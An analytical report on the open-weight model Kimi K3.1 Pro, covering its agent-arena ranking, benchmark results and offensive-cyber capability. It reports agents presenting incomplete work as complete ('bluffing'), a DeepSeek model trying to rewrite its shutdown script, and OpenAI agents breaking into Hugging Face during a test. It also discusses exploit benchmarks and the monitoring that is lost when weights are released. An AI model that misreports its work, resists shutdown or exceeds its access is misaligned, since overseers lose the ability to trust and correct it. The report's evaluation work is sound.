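Arena gives every estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance. The release-day reports give neither that range for K3.1 Pro nor its lead over the next open-weight model, so its first place among open-weight models could be a clear win or close to a tie.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the uncertainty. For a signal that records success or failure, chance moves the average by at most about 0.98 ÷ √n in either direction, where n is the number of sessions with an outcome:

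- If all 17,500 sessions had an outcome, the margin would be 0.7 points.
- If only a tenth did, perhaps because few users click the buttons, it would be 2.3 points.

The margin for the five-signal average would then be between half a point and a little over two points. K3.1 Pro's 4.2-point lead over K3 is hard to explain by chance, but the 0.1-point difference on confirmed success is too small to be meaningful.

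The overall rank is less certain than the score. In Arena's June table, the typical gap between neighbouring models was about 1.2 points, and it has probably narrowed because the ranking now has many more entries. A model in 13th place could easily have been a few places higher or lower with a different set of users. Arena says it has always shown confidence intervals with its scores and marked the ties they imply, and it has long argued that readers should take those ties seriously.

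### Who the users are and what they ask for

The people behind the scores are those who chose to use Agent Mode on Arena's website. In the week that Arena described in June, they gave its agents 160,480 tasks:

| Type of task | Share |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 17.5% |
| Research and looking things up | 10.8% |
| Planning and brainstorming | 10.6% |
| Images and video | 10.2% |
| Creating documents | 9.1% |
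| Debugging code | 8.9% |
| Casual chat | 6.8% |
| Education and tutoring | 5.7% |
| Creative writing | 5.3% |

This is a wider range of work than most tests cover. Arena's examples of demanding sessions include an autopilot for an underwater vehicle, written with a Russian-speaking user, and a Bengali-language project to extend a study website. The mix also makes the ranking more useful to anyone choosing a general assistant for a varied group of people.

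The ranking suits specialised buyers less well. A bank that wants an agent to review loan files can't use an average over website building, tutoring and casual chat to predict how K3.1 Pro would do. The separate scores for work, coding and chat, which Arena added in August, help only a little, because each combines many kinds of task. Companies with strict confidentiality rules are also unlikely to put their real files into a public testing site, so their work is probably underrepresented.

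Agent Arena contains many long tasks and many short requests, although the release-day reports describe the 17,500 sessions as long-running tasks. In June, the average session on the site used tools about 16.5 times, but nearly a quarter of sessions used none. The final turn had at least 128,000 tokens of input in about 32 per cent of sessions, and at least a million in 8 per cent.

### Whether praise means the work was correct

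Users can judge some results at a glance. If a website doesn't load or a document has the wrong title, they will complain. They are less likely to notice an invented source on page nine of a report or a security hole in working code.

In Arena's own data, when users asked for several things at once, agents covered every part in 58 per cent of cases, left a part incomplete in 34 per cent and dropped a part without saying so in 8 per cent. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents incomplete work as complete. A user who doesn't notice the gap may thank the agent and click "approve", and the task then counts as a success on two signals.

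Steerability could also reward the wrong behaviour. When users corrected an agent, it sounded firm in 26 per cent of cases, but it declined to make the change in only 2.7 per cent and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4 per cent. An agent that carries out a mistaken correction will usually please the user more than one that refuses. K3.1 Pro's +6.5 per cent on this signal is good evidence that it needs few corrections and handles them to users' satisfaction, but weaker evidence that its final work is right.

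Arena combines user feedback with errors that its software detects, so a failed command counts against the model even if the user never sees it. Arena has also introduced rankings that adjust for factual accuracy, though these cover its text and search arenas. For a separate index of agent misbehaviour, it reviews whole sessions.

These measures address part of the problem. K3.1 Pro's largest lead over K3 is on command-line errors, which don't depend on the user's mood, so the improvement is more credible than if it were based on praise alone. But a command can run without error and still do the wrong thing. For work where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, such as accounts or medical summaries, an expert should check a sample of the model's results before anyone relies on the ranking.

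### Arena's commercial interests

Arena has investors to satisfy. It announced a $150 million Series A venture round led by Felicis and UC Investments. In October 2026, it reported raising another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Model developers are among the likely customers. *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, lists private test campaigns and tuning models before release among the uses of Arena's data. One of Arena's examples from June is a session run by an "anonymous model", so models appear on the site before users know their names.

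Private testing can distort a ranking even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each measured score by about one point. The highest-scoring version will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the developer will naturally release that one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena's chat ranking before releasing Llama 4. Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing and that it published scores only for released versions.

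That reply is a partial answer. New sessions after the launch gradually correct a lucky score, especially because Agent Arena gives recent sessions more weight. But a developer that runs more tests learns more about what Arena's users like, and that knowledge can be valuable. When Arena trained an open image model on five million of its users' votes, the model rose to second place on Arena's own image ranking. There is no evidence that Moonshot did anything similar with K3.1 Pro.

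Arena also competes with the companies it ranks. Its product Max sends each request to the model best suited to it, and in October Arena advertised that a new version achieved "frontier performance in Agent Arena" at 37 per cent lower cost than the top models. Arena therefore designs and marks a test that its own product enters. This is a reason to want outside checks, although it gives Arena no obvious reason to favour Moonshot.

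Arena has released the software behind its vote-based rankings, published its leaderboard history as a dataset and funded independent research on evaluation. Outsiders can use these to study how scores changed over time. To recalculate Agent Arena's scores, they would also need the underlying sessions, which contain users' work and would be hard to publish safely.

### What the ranking means for a private copy

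The sessions counted by 4 November took place before the weights were public, so they almost certainly ran on Moonshot's service or on servers it had approved. They also used Max, the model's highest reasoning level. The ranking therefore measures K3.1 Pro under close to ideal conditions, and someone running their own copy may get different results.

A correctly installed copy of the files Moonshot published should perform like the hosted model. Compressed versions produce some different tokens, and because Agent Arena has no entry for a compressed version, its ranking doesn't show how those differences affect a session with dozens of commands.

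The Max score does not cover the lower reasoning levels, which people with slow or busy servers may choose to save time. Lower levels aren't always worse. Narayanan found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, although the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. All three levels are worth trying.

Nearly a third of the sessions on Arena's site in June ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input. A private server with little memory left after loading the weights may have to cut off long conversations or serve fewer people at once.

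Arena gives every model the same harness (the tools and instructions it works with), but a company will probably use its own or a product such as Kimi Code. Arena tested 21 combinations of models and coding harnesses and found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

An organisation can use Arena's method to check its own copy. It would assign each new task at random to the private copy or Moonshot's API, record whether the user accepted the result, and compare the two acceptance rates. It would need about 400 tasks for each version to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and about 1,600 to detect a difference of 5. Smaller teams can also count failed commands. In Arena's June data, sessions that used bash ran about 18 commands on average, so a few dozen sessions would reveal a copy with badly broken tool calls. The organisation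 should use only tasks that it is allowed to share with Moonshot.

### Where K3.1 Pro stands in December

The 13th place is now a month old, and Arena has changed the ranking since. On 18 November, it replaced the old overall score with the Agent Arena Index, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a copy of Arena's changelog. The main changes affect how to read K3.1 Pro's result:

- Arena dropped the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. With equal weights and the early-November figures, this alone would raise K3.1 Pro's average from 5.1 to 6.5 per cent. Other models' averages changed too, so it wouldn't necessarily gain any places.
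- Arena now compares scores with a fixed set of established models. A model's score should no longer fall just because stronger competitors arrive, as K3's probably did between July and November.
- Confirmed success is now called task completion, but Arena measures it in the same way.
- Separate indexes now cover work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering.

A December index score is therefore not comparable with the +5.1 per cent from early November, even though both describe the same model.

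Arena also added more than a dozen agent entries between 9 November and 3 December, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Qwen4-Max. Several are likely to rank above K3.1 Pro, so it has probably fallen below 13th place overall.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead among open-weight models is also in doubt. It ranked first among them in early November, but Arena added GLM-5.4 on 2 December and MiniMax-M4 on 3 December, and the Chinese companies behind those models have published the weights of earlier ones. Anyone relying on the November result in December would need to check the live index, find out which models have downloadable weights, and compare the confidence intervals as well as the ranks.

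## How other test results compare

Agent Arena averages over whatever tasks its users bring. Tests with fixed tasks show more clearly which kinds of work K3.1 Pro does well, and the model's results on them are very uneven. It beats every rival in Moonshot's comparison on one long coding test, but scores less than half the leader's score on another.

### Moonshot's own results

At launch, Moonshot published a table of results, which 问舟 reproduces in part. The selection below adds a financial test that Franzen lists. All scores are percentages, and each model was set to its highest reasoning level.

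| Test | What the model has to do | K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish realistic command-line jobs with limited resources | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | 42.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | Keep working on a long coding task | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Program Bench | Rebuild a whole program | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 29.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on the command line | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
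| PostTrain Bench | Improve a small language model by training it | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 | 30.5 |
| BenchCAD, with tools | Reconstruct 3D objects | 92.7 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 81.6 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 | Analyse financial documents | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 | – |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 92.1 | 90.8 | 91.5 | – |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | Solve Moonshot's private engineering tasks in many steps | 61.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 | 51.5 |

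K3.1 Pro leads Opus 5.5 by 5.4 points on SWE-Marathon but trails it by 33.5 on Program Bench, although both tests involve long programming work. A buyer can't judge the model's coding ability from either score alone. On Program Bench, it barely beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs far less.

NVIDIA lists a ProgramBench score of 77.8 for the older K3, much higher than K3.1 Pro's score. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules, since K3.1 Pro improved so much on other coding tests. For example, one set of rules might give credit for partly working programs.

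Moonshot AI's table includes several tests on which another model outscores K3.1 Pro, including the company's own Kimi Code Bench. GPT-6 Astra leads K3.1 Pro by 5.3 points on that test, where K3 scored 55.95 per cent according to Moonshot AI. Including these results makes the table more credible, although the company still chose which tests to show.

Even with the weights, outsiders cannot check Moonshot's results on its private tests, because they don't have the tasks. Before the weights came out, Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures, which was too strong because the API was already open.

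### Why two testers get different scores

Artificial Analysis also ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ranked K3.1 Pro first with 67 per cent, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 64. In Moonshot's table, however, K3.1 Pro is just behind Opus 5.5.

The disagreement is very small. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* gives the more exact figure of 67.2 per cent, 1.5 points above Moonshot's 65.7. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that each model attempts 66 tasks three times, so the difference is equivalent to three attempts out of 198. At a pass rate of about two thirds, chance alone could move a model's score by up to 6.5 points either way, so neither tester has shown which of the two models is better at this work.

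Larger differences can come from the agent software, or harness, which controls how much of a command's output the model receives, how long the model may work and what happens when the conversation gets too long. If a command produces a log of 50,000 lines and the harness passes on only the first 500, the model may never receive the line describing an error it could have fixed.

Moonshot AI tested K3 at the "max" reasoning level and a temperature of 1.0, according to its model card. A tester who chose a lower reasoning level would probably get lower scores. Moonshot's table also lists the Anthropic and OpenAI models "with fallback", which probably means that another model took over when a safety filter blocked a request. If so, their scores partly reflect the replacement model.

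Franzen notes that Moonshot combined its own test results with scores from other sources, and that the agent software and conditions varied. Results on Terminal-Bench-Science suggest that this did not favour Moonshot's model. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 34 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 63 for GPT-6 Astra. Each score is four to five points below the figure in Moonshot's table, so the gaps between the models are nearly the same in both sets of results.

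Which of two models scores higher can depend on whether they are allowed to use tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scores 70.0 per cent with tools and Opus 5.5 scores 67.7 per cent. Artificial Analysis uses a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond and allows no tools. On that test, Opus scores 68 per cent and K3.1 Pro scores 37 per cent. K3.1 Pro seems to do much better on such questions when it can look things up or calculate than when it has to rely on what it learned in training.

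The same model can get very different scores under different test rules. GDP.pdf asks questions about long professional documents, and K3.1 Pro scores 85.7 per cent in Moonshot's table but 31 per cent at Artificial Analysis. Moonshot let the model use Python, whereas Artificial Analysis allows no tools and gives credit only if an answer meets every requirement. A model that meets each requirement 86 per cent of the time would get full marks on a question with eight requirements only about 30 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 scored lower than K3.1 Pro in both tests, with 83.9 per cent in Moonshot's table and 26 per cent at Artificial Analysis.

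### Fewer false claims, on Moonshot's own test

Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro makes fewer false claims than K3, with the rate on its own test falling from 23.4 per cent to 8.3 per cent. If the improvement carries over to ordinary use, it matters more to many organisations than a few points on a coding test, because people often fail to notice false statements.

Moonshot's own test is weaker evidence than an outside one, since the company chose the questions and decided what counted as false. A model can also lower its rate of false answers by declining to answer more often, which some users would welcome and others would find unhelpful. A separate count of correct answers would show whether K3.1 Pro gets more questions right or just declines more of them.

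Artificial Analysis makes that separation in AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. One score is the percentage answered correctly. The other is the percentage of the remaining questions on which the model declined to answer rather than answering wrongly, so higher is better. Artificial Analysis reports that K3, at its low reasoning level, answered 42.4 per cent correctly and declined to answer 23.4 per cent of the rest. It therefore answered about 44 per cent of all questions wrongly. The second score happens to match Moonshot's 23.4 per cent but measures something else.

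So K3 had plenty of room to improve. Anyone who plans to use K3.1 Pro for factual work can compare its two AA-Omniscience scores with K3's at the same reasoning level.

### Why the Intelligence Index keeps changing

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number, which often appears in headlines about K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis revised the index three times between July and December, so the scores below are not all on the same scale.

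| When | Index version | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Before 4.2 | 57 | – | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | 44 | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | – | 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| Report of 4 December | 5 | – | 46 to 47 | 11 to 12 points ahead |

In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's score had fallen 13 points by October because the tests became harder. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered and on which K3 had scored 93.5 per cent. The company also gave more weight to private questions, which developers cannot train on.

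Version 4.3 came three days later and switched to Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. K3 had scored 85.0 per cent on version 2.1 of that test but scored 12.6 per cent on version 4.0. If Terminal-Bench already had its current 10 per cent weight, this change alone would have lowered K3's overall score by about seven points.

K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on the same test, which accounts for much of its 11-point lead over K3 in October. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth out of 215 at launch, although Willison found only Opus 5.5 ahead of it. Artificial Analysis lists some models several times, at different reasoning levels, so extra entries for Opus probably took the other two places above K3.1 Pro.

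Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index four days after the launch, and K3.1 Pro's score fell from 55 to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57. The new version added or upgraded several tests on which the model does poorly, and dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which K3.1 Pro came third.

The tests' weights show where the 12-point gap to Opus 5.5 comes from. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two models' scores on each test, multiplied by that test's weight.

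| Test in version 5 | What the model has to do | Weight | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on the command line | 15% | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write code changes good enough to merge into a real project | 15% | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions without tools | 10% | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
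| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | 31% | 26% | −0.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across business software | 5% | 73% | 70% | −0.2 |

The first four tests account for nearly the whole gap. The FrontierCode score for K3.1 Pro comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews.

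K3.1 Pro's results only partly support the suspicion that it had learned the public tests. Sixty per cent of version 5 rests on private questions or answers, which might raise that suspicion, but the model does badly on the public Terminal-Bench-Science and well on the private AutomationBench-AA.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam give more reason for doubt. When Artificial Analysis replaced the old question set with HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 rose from 61 to 68 per cent and K3.1 Pro fell from 52 to 37. A model that had memorised published answers might lose points when the test's makers corrected the questions. But half of HLE-Diamond tests knowledge rather than reasoning, so a model with weaker knowledge could also score lower without having memorised any answers.

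### The distance to other models

In late October, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the best closed model and 14 ahead of the next open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, at 36. On version 4.3, K3.1 Pro had been 3 points behind the leader.

EconoTimes gives nearly the same gap to the leading closed models in December, 11 to 12 points. That is consistent with a comparison to Opus 5.5, which scored 58 in October. The figure therefore probably leaves out stronger models released in November, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the real gap is likely larger. GLM-5.4 and MiniMax-M4 may also reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over other open-weight models, if their weights are public.

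EconoTimes also mentions that K3.1 Pro at times ranked fourth overall, but that was on the old version of the index. On version 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in October and Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with a score of 50, so K3.1 Pro could be seventh at best.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which keeps one continuous scale for comparisons over time. EconoTimes uses it to estimate that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed US model. That model was not the leader, so the estimate is compatible with a 12-point gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader.

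### Choosing by workload

Praise on social media is a poor basis for choosing a model. Franzen reports an "alleged paid influencer scandal" around K3.1 Pro on X and links to a post by the user elshayib_. The allegation is unproven, and the test scores do not depend on social media posts.

K3.1 Pro is a strong candidate for jobs that a program can check, such as repairing a server, running a data pipeline or updating records in several business systems. AutomationBench-AA tests the last of these with 657 tasks, and a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any of its rules. K3.1 Pro scored 73 per cent, up from 58 for K3, which is good evidence that it can do such work while following the rules, though Gemini 4 Argon scored higher, at 78.

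FrontierCode is the most relevant test for software teams that plan to add the model's code to a large existing project. A language model and a set of tests judge whether a maintainer would accept each change, and one serious fault reduces the score to zero. According to 杨, the criteria include whether the change stays within its task and matches the project's style. K3.1 Pro's low score suggests that its code often works but needs a person to tidy it up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher, at 28 per cent, so the cheaper model is also worth trying for teams that want open weights.

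K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 on two tests of office work, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. Both use Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. On GDPval-AA, K3.1 Pro has 1,846 points and Opus 1,866, so Opus would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. In the more demanding AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives the model thousands of files and asks for finished work such as spreadsheets and presentations. K3.1 Pro has 1,678 points on that test and Opus 1,803, so Opus would win about two comparisons in three. When Artificial Analysis tested K3 in July, K3's analysis was much better than its presentation, so documents for clients deserve a closer check than internal notes.

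Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are clearly better than K3.1 Pro for scientific computing, but a laboratory that cannot send its data to an outside company chooses among open-weight models instead. K3.1 Pro scored 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, far ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 13 per cent and K3 at 8.1 per cent. It also had the highest CritPt score of any open-weight model.

Most of these scores come from the highest reasoning level. Opus 5.5 drops from 58 to 35 on the Intelligence Index at its low level, and Artificial Analysis found that reasoning levels matter more in version 5 than before. An organisation should therefore compare models at the level it will use.

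## Hacking ability and the risk of weights that cannot be recalled

A model that repairs software well is usually also good at finding flaws in it. K3.1 Pro does well at coding and command-line work, and anyone with suitable machines can now run it unsupervised. Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by leaving cybersecurity material out of the training, but this had a modest effect at best. K3.1 Pro is still far better than K3 at exploiting software flaws.

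### What changes once the weights are public

A company that hosts a model can require accounts, log requests, block dangerous ones and ban people who misuse the model. These controls are part of the hosting service, so a download doesn't include them. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), developers lose control of a model when they release its weights.

If Moonshot deleted K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, existing copies would still work, and their owners could pass them on. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) adds that a developer is less able to update safeguards once the files have spread. A weakness discovered after the release therefore stays in the copies people have already downloaded.

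The owner of a hosted model can respond to an accident. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran with its usual safeguards switched off. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI then trained its new model Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. Moonshot could make similar changes to its own K3.1 Pro service, but they wouldn't affect copies on other people's machines.

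Concordia AI, a safety organisation, recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40 per cent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who run downloaded weights start without these filters.

The hardware that K3.1 Pro needs keeps most casual users from misusing a private copy. A well-funded group could rent a suitable server, though, and more people will be able to run the model as hardware gets cheaper.

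### What Moonshot removed

As Moonshot scaled up post-training, its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier explains that the company traced this to security content in the general mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

This precaution stays with the weights, unlike a filter on a website, because it affects what the model learned. It is not permanent, since anyone with a copy can train the model further. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need much the same skill to find flaws in their own software.

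Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin reads this as a promise not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot's wording is looser, because the absolute frontier includes closed models. As evidence that the release meets this aim, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months.

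Moonshot measured the effect on a private test that uses recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target with the usual protections switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
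| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removal cut the released model's gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, to 47.7.

Percentages can understate a change near the top of the scale. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. In terms of odds, K3 solved one task for every two it failed, the version without the removal solved 9.5 for every one it failed, and the released model solved 4.3. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the removal undid about 27 per cent of the gain over K3, so most of the gain remains whether it is measured in percentages or in log odds.

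The last column of the table is calculated rather than reported by Moonshot. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the test probably has 21 tasks. If so, the model's score fell by two tasks after the removal, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ten-task improvement over K3 is too large to be explained by chance.

The comparison with DeepSeek is just as fragile. In Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro solved one task fewer than V4.1 Flash, the strongest open-weight model in the comparison. Without the removal, it would have solved one more than V4.1 Flash.

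### What outside tests found

Artificial Analysis also found a large increase. On CyberGym, which gives a model the source code and a description of a known flaw and asks it to trigger the flaw, K3 scored 58 per cent and K3.1 Pro scored 95 per cent. On Artificial Analysis's own Cyber Index, the score rose from 41 to 64 per cent. Artificial Analysis couldn't measure the effect of the removal, because it had no version of K3.1 Pro without the removal to test. But its results confirm that K3.1 Pro is much more capable than K3 in this field, despite the precaution.

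K3.1 Pro looks much weaker in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), a ranking updated on 25 November. BB Arena gives each model 100 "labs", which are practice websites and programming interfaces with flaws from its own security research. To solve a lab, the model has to prove all four of its stages.

| | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
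| Labs solved, of 100 | 22 | 21 | 12 |
| Stages proved, of 400 | 178 | 168 | 132 |
| Average time per lab | 24.3 min | 24.7 min | 24.6 min |
| Tokens per second | 72 | 146 | 26 |
| Tokens used | 705 million | 4.66 billion | 421 million |
| Total cost | $923 | $33 | $178 |

A model can score 81 per cent on one test and 12 per cent on another because the tests give it different amounts of information. Moonshot tells the model roughly where to look and lets it read the source code. BB Arena provides neither the hint nor the code, so the model must first discover that a flaw exists. The targets also differ, and breaking a website takes different knowledge from breaking an operating system.

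The scoring rules widen the gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5 because an unfinished lab earns no credit. K3.1 Pro proved a third of all the stages but often failed to finish the sequence. It reached 74 per cent of Opus 5's total in stages, but 55 per cent in solved labs.

Slow speed may also have limited how many labs K3.1 Pro solved. Most models in the ranking averaged close to 25 minutes per lab, which suggests a time limit. DeepSeek's model used 11 times as many tokens as K3.1 Pro in about the same time. K3.1 Pro ran at a third of the speed that Artificial Analysis measured on Moonshot's service in October, so it might solve more labs on a faster server.

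With BB Arena's 100 labs, chance alone could produce a gap of about ten between two models, so K3.1 Pro's deficit of nine is suggestive but not conclusive. The ranking also omits 11 model configurations because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten labs, and some of these may be more capable than the top-ranked model. BB Arena sells practice labs for training AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour one developer.

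Moonshot and BB Arena tested different skills, but both place DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ahead of K3.1 Pro. That agreement is better evidence for Moonshot's claim about freely available models than Moonshot's one-task margin. Results for both models on CyberGym would add a third comparison.

### Government tests of K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined K3 in July and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

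One of their tests was ExploitBench, with 41 tasks on flaws in the engine that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field in June. ExploitBench gives credit for progress towards an attack, whereas Moonshot's test, on which K3 scored 33.3 per cent, counts only the final stage, in which the model runs its own code on the target. K3 never reached that stage on ExploitBench, while the strongest models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Moonshot's tasks must therefore have been considerably easier for K3.

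The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best US models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded network would be harder to attack.

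K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, whereas the institutes had to switch off the protections around the US models to measure their full ability.

The security company Irregular also tested K3, using a private copy of the published weights. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on short technical tasks and was particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as earlier open-weight models once it had the weights.

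All of these tests were run on K3. K3.1 Pro scores much higher than K3 in Moonshot's and Artificial Analysis' tests, so K3's results are best treated as a minimum for K3.1 Pro. Running the network simulation on K3.1 Pro would be especially useful, because it measures a complete attack and the results could be compared with those of older models.

### Whether existing models are the right comparison

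Defenders of releases like this one argue that withholding a model protects nobody from abilities that other published models already have. On this view, the relevant risk is the extra harm that K3.1 Pro makes possible, and an attacker who can download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains little from K3.1 Pro. OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. It tried to establish the worst the model could do, and found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. That result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

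Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that offensive hacking ability has already spread and cannot be taken back. In its view, freely available models are now extremely useful for various kinds of attack, so organisations should focus on preparing for them.

Moonshot argues that open weights also have benefits, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A bank or hospital that is not allowed to send its code to an outside company can examine it with a private copy of the model. Fortune (2026) reports that some security experts similarly thought the world would be safer if every defender had Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to chosen partners.

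Critics object that the standard moves as other open-weight models improve. K3 was ahead of the strongest earlier open-weight model when Moonshot published it in July. By October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's test, more than two and a half times K3's score. A score of 81 per cent would have been far beyond any open-weight model on that test in July, but by October it fell within Moonshot's stated aim, even though the damage such a model could do had not changed.

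Small steps have a similar effect. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points above the previous best, each can call its own contribution marginal, but together they have raised the best score by 20 points. A relative rule restrains only the leading developer, and some developer always has a commercial reason to take the lead.

Moonshot's comparison with closed models is even more generous. A closed model may be more capable, but its users normally have accounts, and its owner can watch for abuse. Weights that match a three-month-old closed model therefore give unsupervised users capabilities they did not have before. Three months is also a short time for a hospital or town council to repair its old systems.

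*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, takes a middle position. The company compared its Inkling models with existing open-weight models before release, but it considers a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It prefers to widen access in stages, with each step depending on evidence from the last. A model that is too risky to publish now may become safe to publish later, once defences have improved.

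The critics have the stronger argument about the standard. Comparing a release with public models helps to estimate how much danger it adds, but judging whether the resulting danger is acceptable also requires a fixed limit. The defenders' point about benefits still holds, but how much it matters depends on whether organisations repair flaws faster than attackers find them, which none of the tests measures.

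### How other developers decide

DeepSeek has described a system that combines both kinds of limit. On 3 December, it posted a 12-page summary of a risk policy on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model gets a separate rating in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). One dangerous skill can therefore lead to restrictions even if the model's average is mediocre.

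| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, testing without service filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

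A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek would not accept, whatever other companies have released. The analysis covers where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what they could do with it. Releasing the weights requires a separate approval from offering the model on DeepSeek's own website.

On Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro would be at L1 for cyberattacks under this scheme. The version without the removal would be at L2 and need much closer scrutiny. How carefully a company examines a release could thus depend on a single task in a short test, which is a good reason to use several tests and allow for chance.

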